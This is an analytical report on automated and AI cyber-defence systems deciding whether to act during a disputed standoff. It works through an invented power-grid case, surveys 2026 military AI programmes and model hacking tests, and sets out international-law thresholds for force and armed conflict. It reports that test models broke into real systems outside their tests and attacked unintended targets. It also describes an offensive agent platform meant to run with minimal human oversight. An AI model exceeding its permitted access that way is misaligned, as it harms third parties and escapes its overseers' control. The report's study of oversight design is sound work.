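# Automated systems acting when it is disputed whether hostilities have begun

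## What the problem is and which systems face it

Governments and companies rely on automated systems to defend computer networks, watch airspace and borders, and shoot down incoming missiles. An automated system is software or a weapon that acts on its inputs without a person approving each action. Its designers can give it one set of rules for peacetime and a more permissive set for war. But sometimes states confront each other and nobody with the authority to decide has settled whether the confrontation is a conflict. The system must still either act or wait.

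An invented example, the grid case, shows the difficulty. Warships of two states, A and B, have faced each other for nine days in a strait that both claim, and neither navy has fired. At 2:10 a.m., a defence agent on A's electricity network, a language-model program that detects and responds to intrusions, finds malware on engineers' workstations at several substations. The malware has not yet done anything and seems to have been there for months. Its code resembles tools that A's intelligence service has linked to B. While the agent is still examining it, a server abroad starts sending it short encrypted commands, and the network's logs show no earlier traffic of that kind. The commands may be the start of a blackout, a routine check that the malware still works, or an order to erase itself because B's operators have become nervous too.

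The agent may have only seconds. It could cut the affected substations off from the rest of the control network, which would leave engineers without remote control of them for some hours. It could delete the malware, which would also destroy much of the evidence. Or it could break into the foreign server and stop the commands there. That would be an active response, a defensive measure that affects computers or equipment outside the defender's own systems. A's government has not said whether it considers itself in conflict with B, and B denies everything. The night engineer at the grid company could not settle whether the two are in conflict, even if the agent had time to ask.

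Specialists already plan for situations much like this. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe a scenario in which a defence system finds malicious commands aimed at a substation's protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. Within milliseconds the system isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks outside addresses and sets up decoys. It is not allowed to change the relays' logic or throw physical switches without a person's authorization. The researchers worry that the permitted steps, though modest, can still disturb grids across a border without any individual having chosen them. A naval standoff makes this more dangerous, because the neighbouring country then has a reason to read the disturbance as an attack.

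### The gray zone

Scholars call the situation between A and B the gray zone, meaning hostile state activity above ordinary rivalry but below open war, often deniable or gradual. Michael Mazarr (2015), in *Mastering the Gray Zone*, describes campaigns that pursue political aims with mostly non-military tools, stay below the thresholds that would trigger a conventional war, and advance in small steps instead of seeking a quick, decisive result. Frank Hoffman (2018), in *Examining Complex Forms of Conflict*, sets the upper limit at organised armed violence. He includes covert or illegal acts below that limit, such as subversion and the abuse of legal processes, when they are part of a plan to gain strategic advantage. On either account, the dormant malware in A's substations belongs in the gray zone. A blackout is harder to place because people may die from it even though nobody fires a weapon.

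States have good reasons to keep the status of a confrontation unclear. The attacker gets part of what it wants at less risk, since each step is too small to justify a war and a denial gives the victim's allies an excuse to stay out. The victim may also prefer ambiguity, because a government is under less pressure to retaliate for something it has not called an attack. The law has its own thresholds for force, armed attack and armed conflict, and a careful attacker stays below them or close enough that lawyers can dispute whether it crossed them. Automation adds a further incentive. If the victim's software keeps its peacetime settings until an official changes them, the attacker gains from every hour that the victim's officials spend disagreeing.

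American doctrine goes further and treats constant contact as the normal condition of cyberspace. Under persistent engagement, which US Cyber Command adopted in 2018, US forces contest adversaries continuously, including on networks outside the United States, rather than waiting to punish a serious attack. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, and Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation*, argue that rivals who do this settle into "agreed competition", a tacit understanding about how far they can go. Jason Healey (2019), in *The implications of persistent (and permanent) engagement in cyberspace*, is less sure, arguing that pushing back might reduce hostile activity but might also provoke more of it. In the grid case, A's own operators may well be inside B's grid. If states routinely operate inside each other's networks in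 this way, finding B's malware is weak evidence that a war has begun, whichever view of the doctrine is right.

By 2026 an intrusion could occur without a hostile government behind it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that four American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) were testing their models' security skills that summer when the models got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with leaked credentials. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled some 1.5 million accounts, and argues that it becomes much harder to trace who did what when a few people act through that many agents. A defence agent that finds an intruder during a crisis therefore has to consider that nobody may have intended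 the intrusion.

### Systems that watch, defend and fire

How much harm a mistake can do depends heavily on what the system is able to touch.

Some systems only watch for possible threats and warn people about them. Early-warning radars do this for missiles, and the US Army tool Panoptic Junction does it for computer networks. Their mistakes cause harm when people believe them. Those people may be frightened and short of time, but they at least have a chance to doubt the warning.

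A system that defends a network acts mostly on its owner's computers. It closes connections, locks accounts and quarantines machines. Engineers can reverse many of these steps, but not always before something goes wrong. On an electricity network, for example, a lost connection can matter within minutes.

Other systems fire weapons. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, the US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile with no further human input, and nobody can take back the shot. Software that breaks into other people's computers to disable them is more like Phalanx than like a firewall, even though it runs on the same sort of machine as a firewall and its makers may call it defence. The active response open to A's agent is of this kind.

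### Automation, autonomy and control in advance

Automated and autonomous systems differ in degree, and the useful measure is how much the system chooses for itself. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish three levels in network defence. At the lowest, software runs a fixed playbook in which a given alarm triggers a given block. At the next, adaptive systems adjust their response to the context within tight limits. At the highest, a fully agentic system would select among several permitted responses without a person authorizing the choice at the time. Yazdinejad and colleagues regard such systems as largely conceptual or at an early stage, and they do not count a system as agentic if it only runs a playbook quickly or stops for confirmation.

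Humans control the higher levels in advance, by deciding which actions the system may take, how confident it must be, and where it has to stop and ask. In the grid case, the person who in effect decided whether A's agent could break into a foreign server may have done so the year before, when no standoff was in view. That person can answer for the decision, but they had to guess at the political situation in which it would take effect, and a guess made in quiet times may suit a crisis badly. The obvious remedy, where time allows, is to have a person make the choice during the event.

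Yazdinejad and colleagues call the mismatch between machine speed and human procedure a governance latency gap. They contrast the milliseconds in which a grid might have to isolate a compromised substation with the minutes or longer that regulatory procedures take. The contrast is fair for electrical faults, which protection relays have long cleared without human approval. It is less clearly right for intrusions. If malware sits in a substation for months, the operator has months to find it, and only the last step, the command that opens the breakers, happens at machine speed. How much autonomy a defence agent needs therefore depends a good deal on whether it has to find the malware or block that command.

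### What armed forces were building in 2026

The most detailed public information comes from the United States Army. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, initially nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel, to build AI agents for a handful of jobs. By October it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. Such a team normally consists of people who hunt for intruders on military networks. The agents trained in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before the command let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where human operators check their work and retrain them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none had yet strayed. He also described a plan to write guardrails from human experience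 and then reduce them step by step, so the present level of supervision is only a starting point.

Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, comes closest to the agent in the grid case. Its agents would use data from the Army's network sensors to defend automatically against threats too fast for human analysts. The Army asked vendors for confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust, an audit trail for every action, a switch that halts pending autonomous actions within seconds, and an undo function (Lawrence 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, described agents responding with a human operator, or perhaps in future on their own, and acknowledged that policy and legal questions remain. The Army received more than 100 submissions and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology (Harper 2026,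 *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

Britain has similar civilian plans. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is building Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure.

ECHOTRIBBLE is another Army Cyber Command programme. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on documents obtained by The Intercept, describes it as a platform for agents that find their own way through computer infrastructure and "neutralize" the threats or targets they identify. In a question-and-answer document, the Army told vendors that the main focus was offensive missions and that neutralizing a threat could mean disabling it, permanently or temporarily, or deleting it from the target. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that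 document and adds details from public records. The organisation that runs the effort with the command requires the tool to work with "minimal human oversight". One of its slides shows the software landing on a laptop, finding other devices nearby and making a copy of itself adapted to each one.

ECHOTRIBBLE was still an early-stage project in October. On 8 October the assessors picked one company's bid from 65 white papers, but the contract had yet to follow. The slides schedule a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. Since the project had no contract in October, the same six-month estimate puts delivery in spring 2027 at the earliest. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous", since AI systems have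 already attacked systems that were not their targets. His campaign may colour his view, but the summer's incidents support his point that such attacks have already happened. The wording of the Army's documents matters here as much as the software, because "threats/targets" combines two categories that a peacetime rule would keep separate.

For physical weapons, the main development is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), aims for initial operation by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type needs authorization from Congress, though according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing authorities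 if no law came. The approved mission concerns building unmanned systems cheaply and in quantity. It does not specify what those systems should do in a confrontation that nobody has yet called a war.

### The argument from speed

The case for letting such systems act alone is that attackers will not give people time to confer. The NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Pugh described an exercise in which 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon play through a scenario of thousands of simultaneous autonomous cyberattacks, more than any human staff could examine individually before responding.

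The strongest experimental support comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and the median was 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. This was quick progress from April, when the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, finished a much easier range in only 3 of 10 attempts in AI Security Institute tests.

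Three conditions limit what follows from the December result. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also stresses these conditions. The lack of safeguards in the test gives state A little reassurance, since a government that trains its own model need not include any. The lack of defenders matters more, because the test cannot show how such an attacker would fare against a defence agent, or even against alert night-shift staff.

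Fifteen hours is about two working shifts, long enough for people to notice an intruder and discuss what to do. The result is therefore better evidence that intrusions can be cheap and numerous than that defenders must react in a split second. A hundred runs at the median price would cost about $17,000, and a defender facing a hundred intrusions at this pace would be short of analysts rather than time. This supports automating detection and containment on the defender's own network, but gives much less support to automatic action against someone else's.

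Speed also helps attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in remarks reported by Martin that attack suits automation better than defence does. An attacker's software can detect whether an exploit worked. Defence often has no such signal, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. He concludes that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that agentic defence is not ready for organisations to rely on. Martin adds that by September 2026 nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the warnings. Chismon's position is the more cautious one, and for actions that could black out a city it is probably right for now. But it leaves the defender worse off whenever the attack is real and the person is slow to act.

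### Acting too soon and waiting too long

The designers of A's agent therefore have two errors to guard against. One is the false alarm, in which the agent treats a harmless event as an attack. Suppose the commands in the grid case were only a check on the malware, and A's agent responded by breaking into the foreign server and wiping it. B's officers, nine days into a standoff, would see A attack one of their systems without warning. They might retaliate, and A would then have started hostilities that it wrongly believed had already begun.

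The other error is a missed attack, in which the agent treats an attack as harmless. Suppose the commands were the start of an attack and the agent, still under peacetime rules, logged them and sent a message to the night engineer. The breakers open while he is reading it. Hospitals switch to their generators, and the naval base loses its main power supply. A's ministers are still debating whether war has begun when they learn that it started minutes earlier.

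If A makes its agent slower to act on the same evidence, the agent will fail to respond to more real attacks, and if A makes it quicker, it will strike in response to more harmless events. A can reduce both errors only with better evidence. Without that, it can still choose first responses that do little damage if they are mistaken.

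## The legal tests for force, armed attack and armed conflict

International law has a series of thresholds rather than a single line between peace and war, and crossing each one permits different actions. If A's night engineer asked a government lawyer at 2:10 a.m. whether the country was at war, the lawyer would therefore have to ask what A wanted to do. Domestic statutes such as the US War Powers Resolution add their own tests.

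"Gray zone" is an analysts' term with no legal effect. D'Cunha, Ferraro and Rodenhäuser wrote *'Hybrid threats', 'grey zones', 'competition', and 'proxies'* as legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have entrusted with promoting the law of war. They argue that lawyers should apply the established criteria to the facts, whatever politicians call the situation, and that any difficulty in getting clear information is a factual problem rather than a legal one. That seems right for a burnt warehouse or a cut cable, but it is less convincing for a cyber operation that switches something off without breaking it, because the ICRC itself regards the law on such operations as unsettled.

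The thresholds belong to two bodies of law. The UN Charter and related customary law govern whether a state may use force. The law of war (international humanitarian law) governs how the parties must behave once an armed conflict exists, and it protects victims regardless of who started the fighting. The ICRC's *When Does International Humanitarian Law Apply* (2023) stresses that whether an armed conflict exists is a separate question from whether anyone has used force unlawfully or suffered an armed attack. A and B could therefore be in an armed conflict after a minor skirmish, even if neither had suffered an attack grave enough to justify self-defence. A defence agent designed with a single "war" switch would treat these two legal questions as one.

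| Threshold | Main source | Test | What crossing it permits or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Custom; UN Charter, Article 2(1) | Interference with another state's territory or government functions. States disagree on how much effect a remote cyber operation must have | The wrongdoer must stop and make reparation. The victim may protest and take countermeasures short of force |
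| Forbidden intervention | Custom | Coercion in matters that a state may decide freely | The same |
| Use of force | UN Charter, Article 2(4) | For cyber operations, effects comparable to those of physical force. Threats of force are also unlawful | The victim may go to the Security Council. On the majority view it may not answer with force |
| Armed attack | UN Charter, Article 51 | Force of sufficient scale and effects | The victim may use necessary and proportionate force, and allies may help if it asks. It must report to the Security Council |
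| International armed conflict | Geneva Conventions, common Article 2 | Declared war, occupation or any resort to armed force between states | The law of war binds both sides. They may attack military targets, must spare civilians and must treat captured soldiers as prisoners of war |
| Non-international armed conflict | Geneva Conventions, common Article 3 | Sufficiently intense violence involving at least one organised armed group | A smaller set of rules binds the state and the group |

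### Wrongs that fall short of force

The leading case on several of these thresholds is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), which arose from American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The Court treated sovereignty as covering a state's land, internal waters, territorial sea and airspace, so laying mines in another state's port infringes that state's sovereignty.

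Malware is harder to classify because nobody physically crosses the border. Britain holds that sovereignty is only a principle and that breaching it has no legal consequences in itself. An essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL) calls Britain the "arch sceptic" and notes that most states with a published view apply sovereignty to cyberspace. The United States is somewhere in between. In a 2016 speech described in Visek's *International Law and Cyberspace* (2024), Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a remote operation on devices in another country does not automatically violate international law, particularly if it has little or no effect.

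The test for intervention is narrower: the operation must be coercive and must bear on something the victim is entitled to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03*, a worked legal problem hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, applies this test to facts close to the grid case. A state's intelligence service hides remote-control equipment in computers bound for a neighbour's power company and later cuts electricity to tens of thousands of households. If the aim was to force the neighbour to change its treatment of an ethnic minority, the operation was an unlawful intervention, whether or not the neighbour gave in. If nobody can show an aim of that kind, the claim fails. Undiscovered malware is hard to call coercive, because it puts no pressure on anyone.

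Electricity networks have no special protection in peacetime. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended that states should not damage critical infrastructure by cyber means, but only as a voluntary norm tied to existing obligations. The Cyber Law Toolkit concludes that no separate prohibition has emerged, partly because cyber operations against critical infrastructure have become frequent and states able to condemn them have mostly not done so.

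### Force, armed attack and the gap between them

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids both the use and the threat of force. Most lawyers judge a cyber operation by whether its consequences resemble those of a physical attack. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs acknowledges in *Finland published its positions on public international law in cyberspace* that there is no established definition of when a cyberattack amounts to a use of force or to an armed attack. Some governments accept that non-physical harm could qualify. One national position reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force* counts damage to the victim's "critical infrastructure and/or functioning", which could include a blackout.

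Only the graver uses of force are armed attacks. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from a mere frontier incident by its "scale and effects", but set no numerical threshold for either. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Finland* (2020) requires death, injury or substantial material damage, and says a precise quantitative threshold is impossible. It leaves open whether the collapse of a financial system could qualify. According to Just Security's *Finland sets out key positions on international cyber law*, only France had by then said that it could.

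This leaves a gap in which a state can suffer unlawful force but have no right to reply with force. The United States denies that the gap exists, holding that any unlawful use of force can permit self-defence if the reply is necessary and proportionate. One argument for this view is that a gap rewards an attacker who strikes repeatedly just below the threshold for an armed attack. An objection is that every minor clash would then entitle a state to use force, with only the limits of necessity and proportionality to prevent a war. Finland and most other states that have taken a position reject the American view.

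In its judgment, the International Court of Justice held that states have no right of collective armed response to anything less than an armed attack, and it required the victim to declare that it had been attacked and to ask for help. It expressly declined to decide how a state that suffers a lesser intervention, even one involving force, may itself respond. In the grid case, then, A's allies have no basis for a forcible response until A's government declares that it has been attacked and asks for their help. A system that an ally runs on A's behalf should not treat its own detection of an attack as a substitute for that declaration and request.

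### Self-defence before the attack arrives

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some lawyers read this as requiring a state to wait for the attack. Others accept force against an attack that is imminent. They usually start with the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United States and Britain are among the states that accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Far fewer accept it against a danger that may mature later, which lawyers generally call preventive self-defence.

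Imminence can mean that an attack will happen soon or that the victim is about to lose its last chance of an effective defence. Under the second reading, a state may act once the attacker has committed itself and the victim would lose that chance by waiting, even if the attack is some days away. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations published in 2017, reports that most of its experts preferred this reading and applied it to malware that an attacker can activate remotely. An attack is not imminent when the attacker has only acquired the ability to carry it out. It becomes imminent once the attacker has decided to use the malware and the victim must act or lose the chance to defend itself.

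This test is hard for A's agent to apply. Once malware is in place, the attack may take less than a second, so any moment could be the last chance to stop it. The restraint therefore has to come from the requirement that B's leaders have decided to attack, which network traffic does not show. Necessity adds a limit that is easier to apply. If A can stop the commands by disconnecting its own substations from the control network, it does not need to use force against a foreign server.

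Self-defence can also come too late. In the Cyber Law Toolkit's blackout scenario, investigators traced the cause only after engineers had restored the power, when force was no longer necessary to repel the operation. The Toolkit notes a dissenting argument by the lawyer David Kretzmer that a state which has suffered an armed attack may, under certain conditions, use force to prevent further ones. If the first blackout was an armed attack, malware that remained in other substations would give State A some basis for that argument.

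### When an armed conflict exists

Common Article 2, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applies them to declared war and to any other armed conflict between states, "even if the state of war is not recognized by one of them". The Conventions do not define armed conflict. Courts and governments mostly use the test that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted in 1995 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. Under that test, an armed conflict exists when there is "a resort to armed force between States".

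The 1949 Geneva Conventions use the term "armed conflict" rather than "war" because governments had escaped their obligations by arguing about the word. A state could always call its operation a police action. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) explains that the test therefore depends on the facts, not on a party's denials or motives. Russia called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", but the law of war still applied. If B deliberately sank one of A's ships and pulled sailors from the water, they would be prisoners of war even if both governments called the sinking an accident to avoid a wider war.

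No central body decides whether a conflict exists. Each party must classify the situation for itself, and the ICRC makes its own assessment and usually tells the parties. Although a party's denial has no effect under the legal test, the people running A's network still get the classification from their own government, which may have reasons to delay.

Under the ICRC's test, an attack by one side is enough to start an armed conflict, even if the other does not respond. The target can be civilian infrastructure, and the attacker can be an intelligence agency as well as an army. But the act must be hostile, which excludes accidents and acts by individuals who exceed their orders. A coastguard crew that meets resistance while boarding a foreign fishing boat also does not start an armed conflict, which is a useful exception in a strait that two states claim.

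It is less clear how far the exclusion of mistakes extends to machines. The ICRC's example of a mistake is accidental fire between allies. If A's agent disabled B's equipment because it misread a routine check, the agent would have hit its intended target, under permissions that A had given it. B could reasonably call this a hostile act based on bad judgment, and A would have trouble relying on the exclusion.

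#### Whether one small clash is enough

The majority view is that fighting between states needs no minimum intensity to count as an armed conflict. Lawyers call this the first-shot theory, and the ICRC and the African Union both hold it. It goes back to Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's 1952 commentary on the Geneva Conventions and wrote that neither the length of the conflict nor the amount of slaughter makes a difference.

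In 2010, by contrast, a committee of the International Law Association, a scholarly body, concluded that an armed conflict requires intense fighting, which excludes isolated border clashes and naval incidents. Under this test, a one-sided strike that meets no armed response does not start an armed conflict, however serious it is. *Beginning of International Armed Conflict in the Case of Targeted Killing* (Askary and Hosseinnejad, 2026) sets out the main objection, made by the lawyer Jelena Pejic among others, that soldiers captured in a brief clash would lose prisoner-of-war status when they needed it. Terry Gill has proposed a compromise in which some protective rules apply from the first incident and the full law of war applies only above a threshold. His proposal would require captors to send prisoners home as soon as the incident ended.

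Askary and Hosseinnejad reject the intensity test but want an exception to the first-shot theory. Their example is the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. They argue that a strike on one state's officer in a third country should not by itself start an armed conflict between the attacker and the officer's state, because the law of war would then make it easier to justify killing people whom human rights law protects. Low thresholds have this drawback because the law of war adds protections but also permits attacks on soldiers and military objects that would be unlawful in peacetime.

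The first-shot theory has the better legal support, and the argument that it protects prisoners is hard to rebut. But governments often decline to call small clashes armed conflicts, usually for political reasons. The dispute matters for automated systems because their response could start the armed conflict. If the International Law Association's committee is right, B's single strike might not be enough to start one, but an exchange of fire set off by A's automated defences could be.

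#### Armed groups and proxies

Violence between a state and an armed group counts as a non-international armed conflict only if the group is organised and the violence is sufficiently intense. The phrase used in the Tadić decision is "protracted armed violence". Courts judge organisation by factors such as a command structure and the ability to plan operations, and intensity by factors such as casualties, weapons and the number of clashes. Cyber operations alone will rarely be intense enough. Germany's published position is that even large-scale intrusions and the blocking of internet services would not usually qualify. If A traced its malware to an independent criminal gang, a blackout would be a very serious crime but almost certainly not an armed conflict.

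If B controls the gang, the conflict may be between A and B. The test for this purpose is "overall control", which B has when it supports the gang and also helps to coordinate or plan its operations. Providing only money and equipment is not enough. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 13* applies the test to a group that receives funds, then details of unpublished software flaws, then continuous guidance from a foreign intelligence agency. The funds and the details of the flaws are only preparation, but the guidance makes the foreign state a party to the conflict once the group opens the floodgates of several dams and people die.

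### Cyber operations that stop things without breaking them

During an existing armed conflict, the law of war covers cyber operations connected with it. Outside an armed conflict, experts generally agree that a cyber operation with effects like those of conventional weapons can start an international armed conflict. The ICRC, for example, would treat an operation designed to set a factory on fire in the same way as a missile strike on the factory. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 also accepts that hostilities may consist of cyber operations alone. Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but the manual's experts could not agree on whether it had started an international armed conflict. Physical damage therefore makes the claim that a conflict has begun much stronger, but does not always settle the question.

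A blackout that causes no physical damage is hard to classify. The ICRC says the law is uncertain on whether such disruption would create an armed conflict. In Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary*, Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, reports that the ICRC was equally cautious in 2025, and he agrees with that caution.

Published state positions do not settle the matter, partly because they address different questions. Finland says that the law of war applies only to cyber operations that form part of an armed conflict or amount to one, and that most known cyberattacks did neither. France accepts in principle that a conflict could consist entirely of digital operations if they reached the necessary level of violence. Costa Rica, in a statement quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *International armed conflict*, requires effects comparable to those of conventional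 operations and, like the ICRC, gives a factory fire as an example. None of the three states says plainly that a temporary blackout would be enough.

The same governments go further when they define an "attack" within a war, the act that triggers the detailed rules on targeting. France counts an operation as an attack if the targeted systems stop providing their service, even temporarily. Costa Rica also includes loss of function and has said that encrypting data with ransomware could qualify. Kis Kelemen (2025), in *International Armed Conflicts in Cyberspace*, groups Finland with them because Finland treats data as an object that the law protects. Israel takes the narrower view that an attack must be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. Under this view, shutting off the power at a military airfield is an attack if it is likely to make an aircraft crash.

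The fullest recent count is in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It found that 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, and that 24 had mentioned "attack". Twelve of these accepted some form of loss of function as an attack, six required physical effects, and six had not decided or had not elaborated. Kis Kelemen also counts twelve states with the wider view, but ten with the narrower one, including the United States, because he infers views from statements that address the question only indirectly.

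Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the split with a hypothetical case. During a war, one side prepares data-wiping malware for the control system of a power grid that feeds a military and a civilian data centre. If the resulting failure is likely to start fires, both readings treat the operation as an attack. If the operation will delete data and stop the machines without physical damage, only the wider reading treats it as an attack. In the second case, a commander whose government holds the narrower view would still have to take constant care to spare civilians, but the proportionality rule would not require weighing the expected civilian harm against the military gain.

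This case assumes that the war has already begun, and lawyers disagree about how much A can learn from it. Kis Kelemen reasons that a resort to armed force amounts to an attack, so whatever counts as an attack can start an armed conflict. Schmitt also thinks that an attack suffices. By their reasoning, a blackout could start a war under the wider definition of attack. Costa Rica applies a broad test for attacks but describes the start of a conflict in terms of conventional effects, which makes the link between the two doubtful.

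There are good reasons to keep the tests separate. Inside a war, a wide definition protects civilians. Ireland argues that without one, an operation that disabled a civilian electricity network might escape essential rules, and the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that operations in recent conflicts have disabled essential services. Using the same definition to decide whether a war has begun would also bring in the permission to attack B's warships. A government could reasonably want to protect civilians without permitting such attacks. Kis Kelemen himself concludes that state practice does not yet show that loss of function alone starts an armed conflict, despite a clear trend towards the wider view. The twelve-to-six count is therefore poor authority for instructing A's agent to treat a blackout as the start of a war.

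### The grid case with dormant malware only

Suppose that investigators have established that B planted the malware, and that the new commands were a routine check. Nothing has stopped working.

States would disagree about whether B has breached A's sovereignty. Britain would say that the question has no legal meaning, and the United States would probably point to the absence of effects. Other states could treat the intrusion itself as a breach. B has probably not intervened unlawfully, since it has demanded nothing and A did not know that the malware was there. On the prevailing view, B has not used force or carried out an armed attack. B's ability to black out A's cities does not make an attack imminent if B has not decided to use it.

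Iheuwa (2025), in *From Silent Infiltration to Strategic Risk*, objects that a test based on effects treats a dormant weapon as though nothing had happened until someone activates it, although it has the same potential for harm as a sabotage tool. The objection has merit, but code that gives access for sabotage can look very like code that gives access for spying, and spying by itself does not start an armed conflict. Kis Kelemen argues more narrowly that malware that will cause damage after a delay is comparable to a landmine, and that installing it can already be an attack. The comparison suits a program set to open circuit breakers on a given date better than one that waits for a command that may never come.

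Based on the malware alone, A and B are not in an armed conflict, and A has no right to use force. Under the first-shot theory, one shot in the strait could start an armed conflict between them, even if nothing changed on the network. The law of war would then apply between A and B, and it would cover B's operations against A's grid if they were connected with the fighting.

### The grid case with a blackout

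Now suppose the commands open the breakers. The city and the naval base lose power for nine hours, but the generators work, nobody dies and no equipment burns.

A's claim that B has breached its sovereignty becomes much stronger, because the network has stopped working and the government has to respond. Some lawyers would still hesitate to call a fully reversible outage a breach, and Britain would still object to the rule itself. The claim of intervention now depends on B's purpose, and A has a good case if B wanted to force A's ships out of the strait. It is doubtful under current law that B has used force, though a state that takes the loss of critical services into account could find that it has. The American view of self-defence removes the gap between a use of force and an armed attack, but A must still show that B used force.

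Most lawyers would not call this an armed attack. A minority of the Tallinn Manual's experts would count severe effects on critical infrastructure as an armed attack even without destruction, but a nine-hour outage with working generators might not be severe enough for them.

Whether an armed conflict exists is now open to dispute, whereas before it was fairly clear that none did. The Cyber Law Toolkit treats it as doubtful that a temporary and reversible attack on a power grid is enough, and B's best argument is that the attack caused no damage. A can argue most strongly from the effect on the naval base. The ICRC lists hampering another state's military operations among the acts that show an international armed conflict, and leaving a base without its main power supply during a standoff may fit that description. But the same ICRC paper expresses a reservation about purely disruptive cyber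 operations, so A cannot rely on the list alone. A non-international armed conflict is still ruled out as long as B is responsible.

If a hospital's generator fails and patients die, B has very probably used force, and most experts would say that an international armed conflict has begun. Death was a foreseeable result of cutting the power, so the effects resemble those of a conventional attack. Whether B has carried out an armed attack would depend on scale, for which the law sets no numerical threshold.

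A's government can settle some of this for its own systems in advance by publishing a position and writing it into its military manuals, as Biggio and Kastelic recommend. A should expect B to apply the same position to A's own actions. If A declares that disabling a system is armed force even when nothing breaks, A's agent also uses armed force when it disables B's server.

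## Official statements that a conflict has begun or ended

A's engineers could avoid many of these legal questions by having the defence agent read a setting that the government controls. Under "peace" the agent would only contain intruders on its own network, and under "conflict" it could go further. There is a good case for this, because ministers have intelligence that the agent lacks and must answer for their decisions, while software is badly placed to judge what B's leaders intend. But governments seldom declare that a conflict has begun or ended just to describe the facts. They may be trying to meet a deadline or keep a legal option open, so their statements can mislead a system that relies on them to determine whether a conflict exists.

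The best-documented example is the US War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto to limit wars it had not authorized.

### Two meanings of "hostilities"

The US War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", or into circumstances that clearly indicate hostilities are imminent. Unless Congress authorizes the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of submitting the report or of the date it was due, whichever is earlier (Anderson 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. The limit takes effect without a vote in Congress, so whether it applies depends largely on the meaning of "hostilities", which the law does not define.

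The House Foreign Affairs Committee's report on the bill defined "hostilities" broadly. The drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered it somewhat wider. The term covered "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower working definition, which required US units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with opposing units. Under this definition, hostilities were imminent if hostile fire posed a serious risk to US forces.

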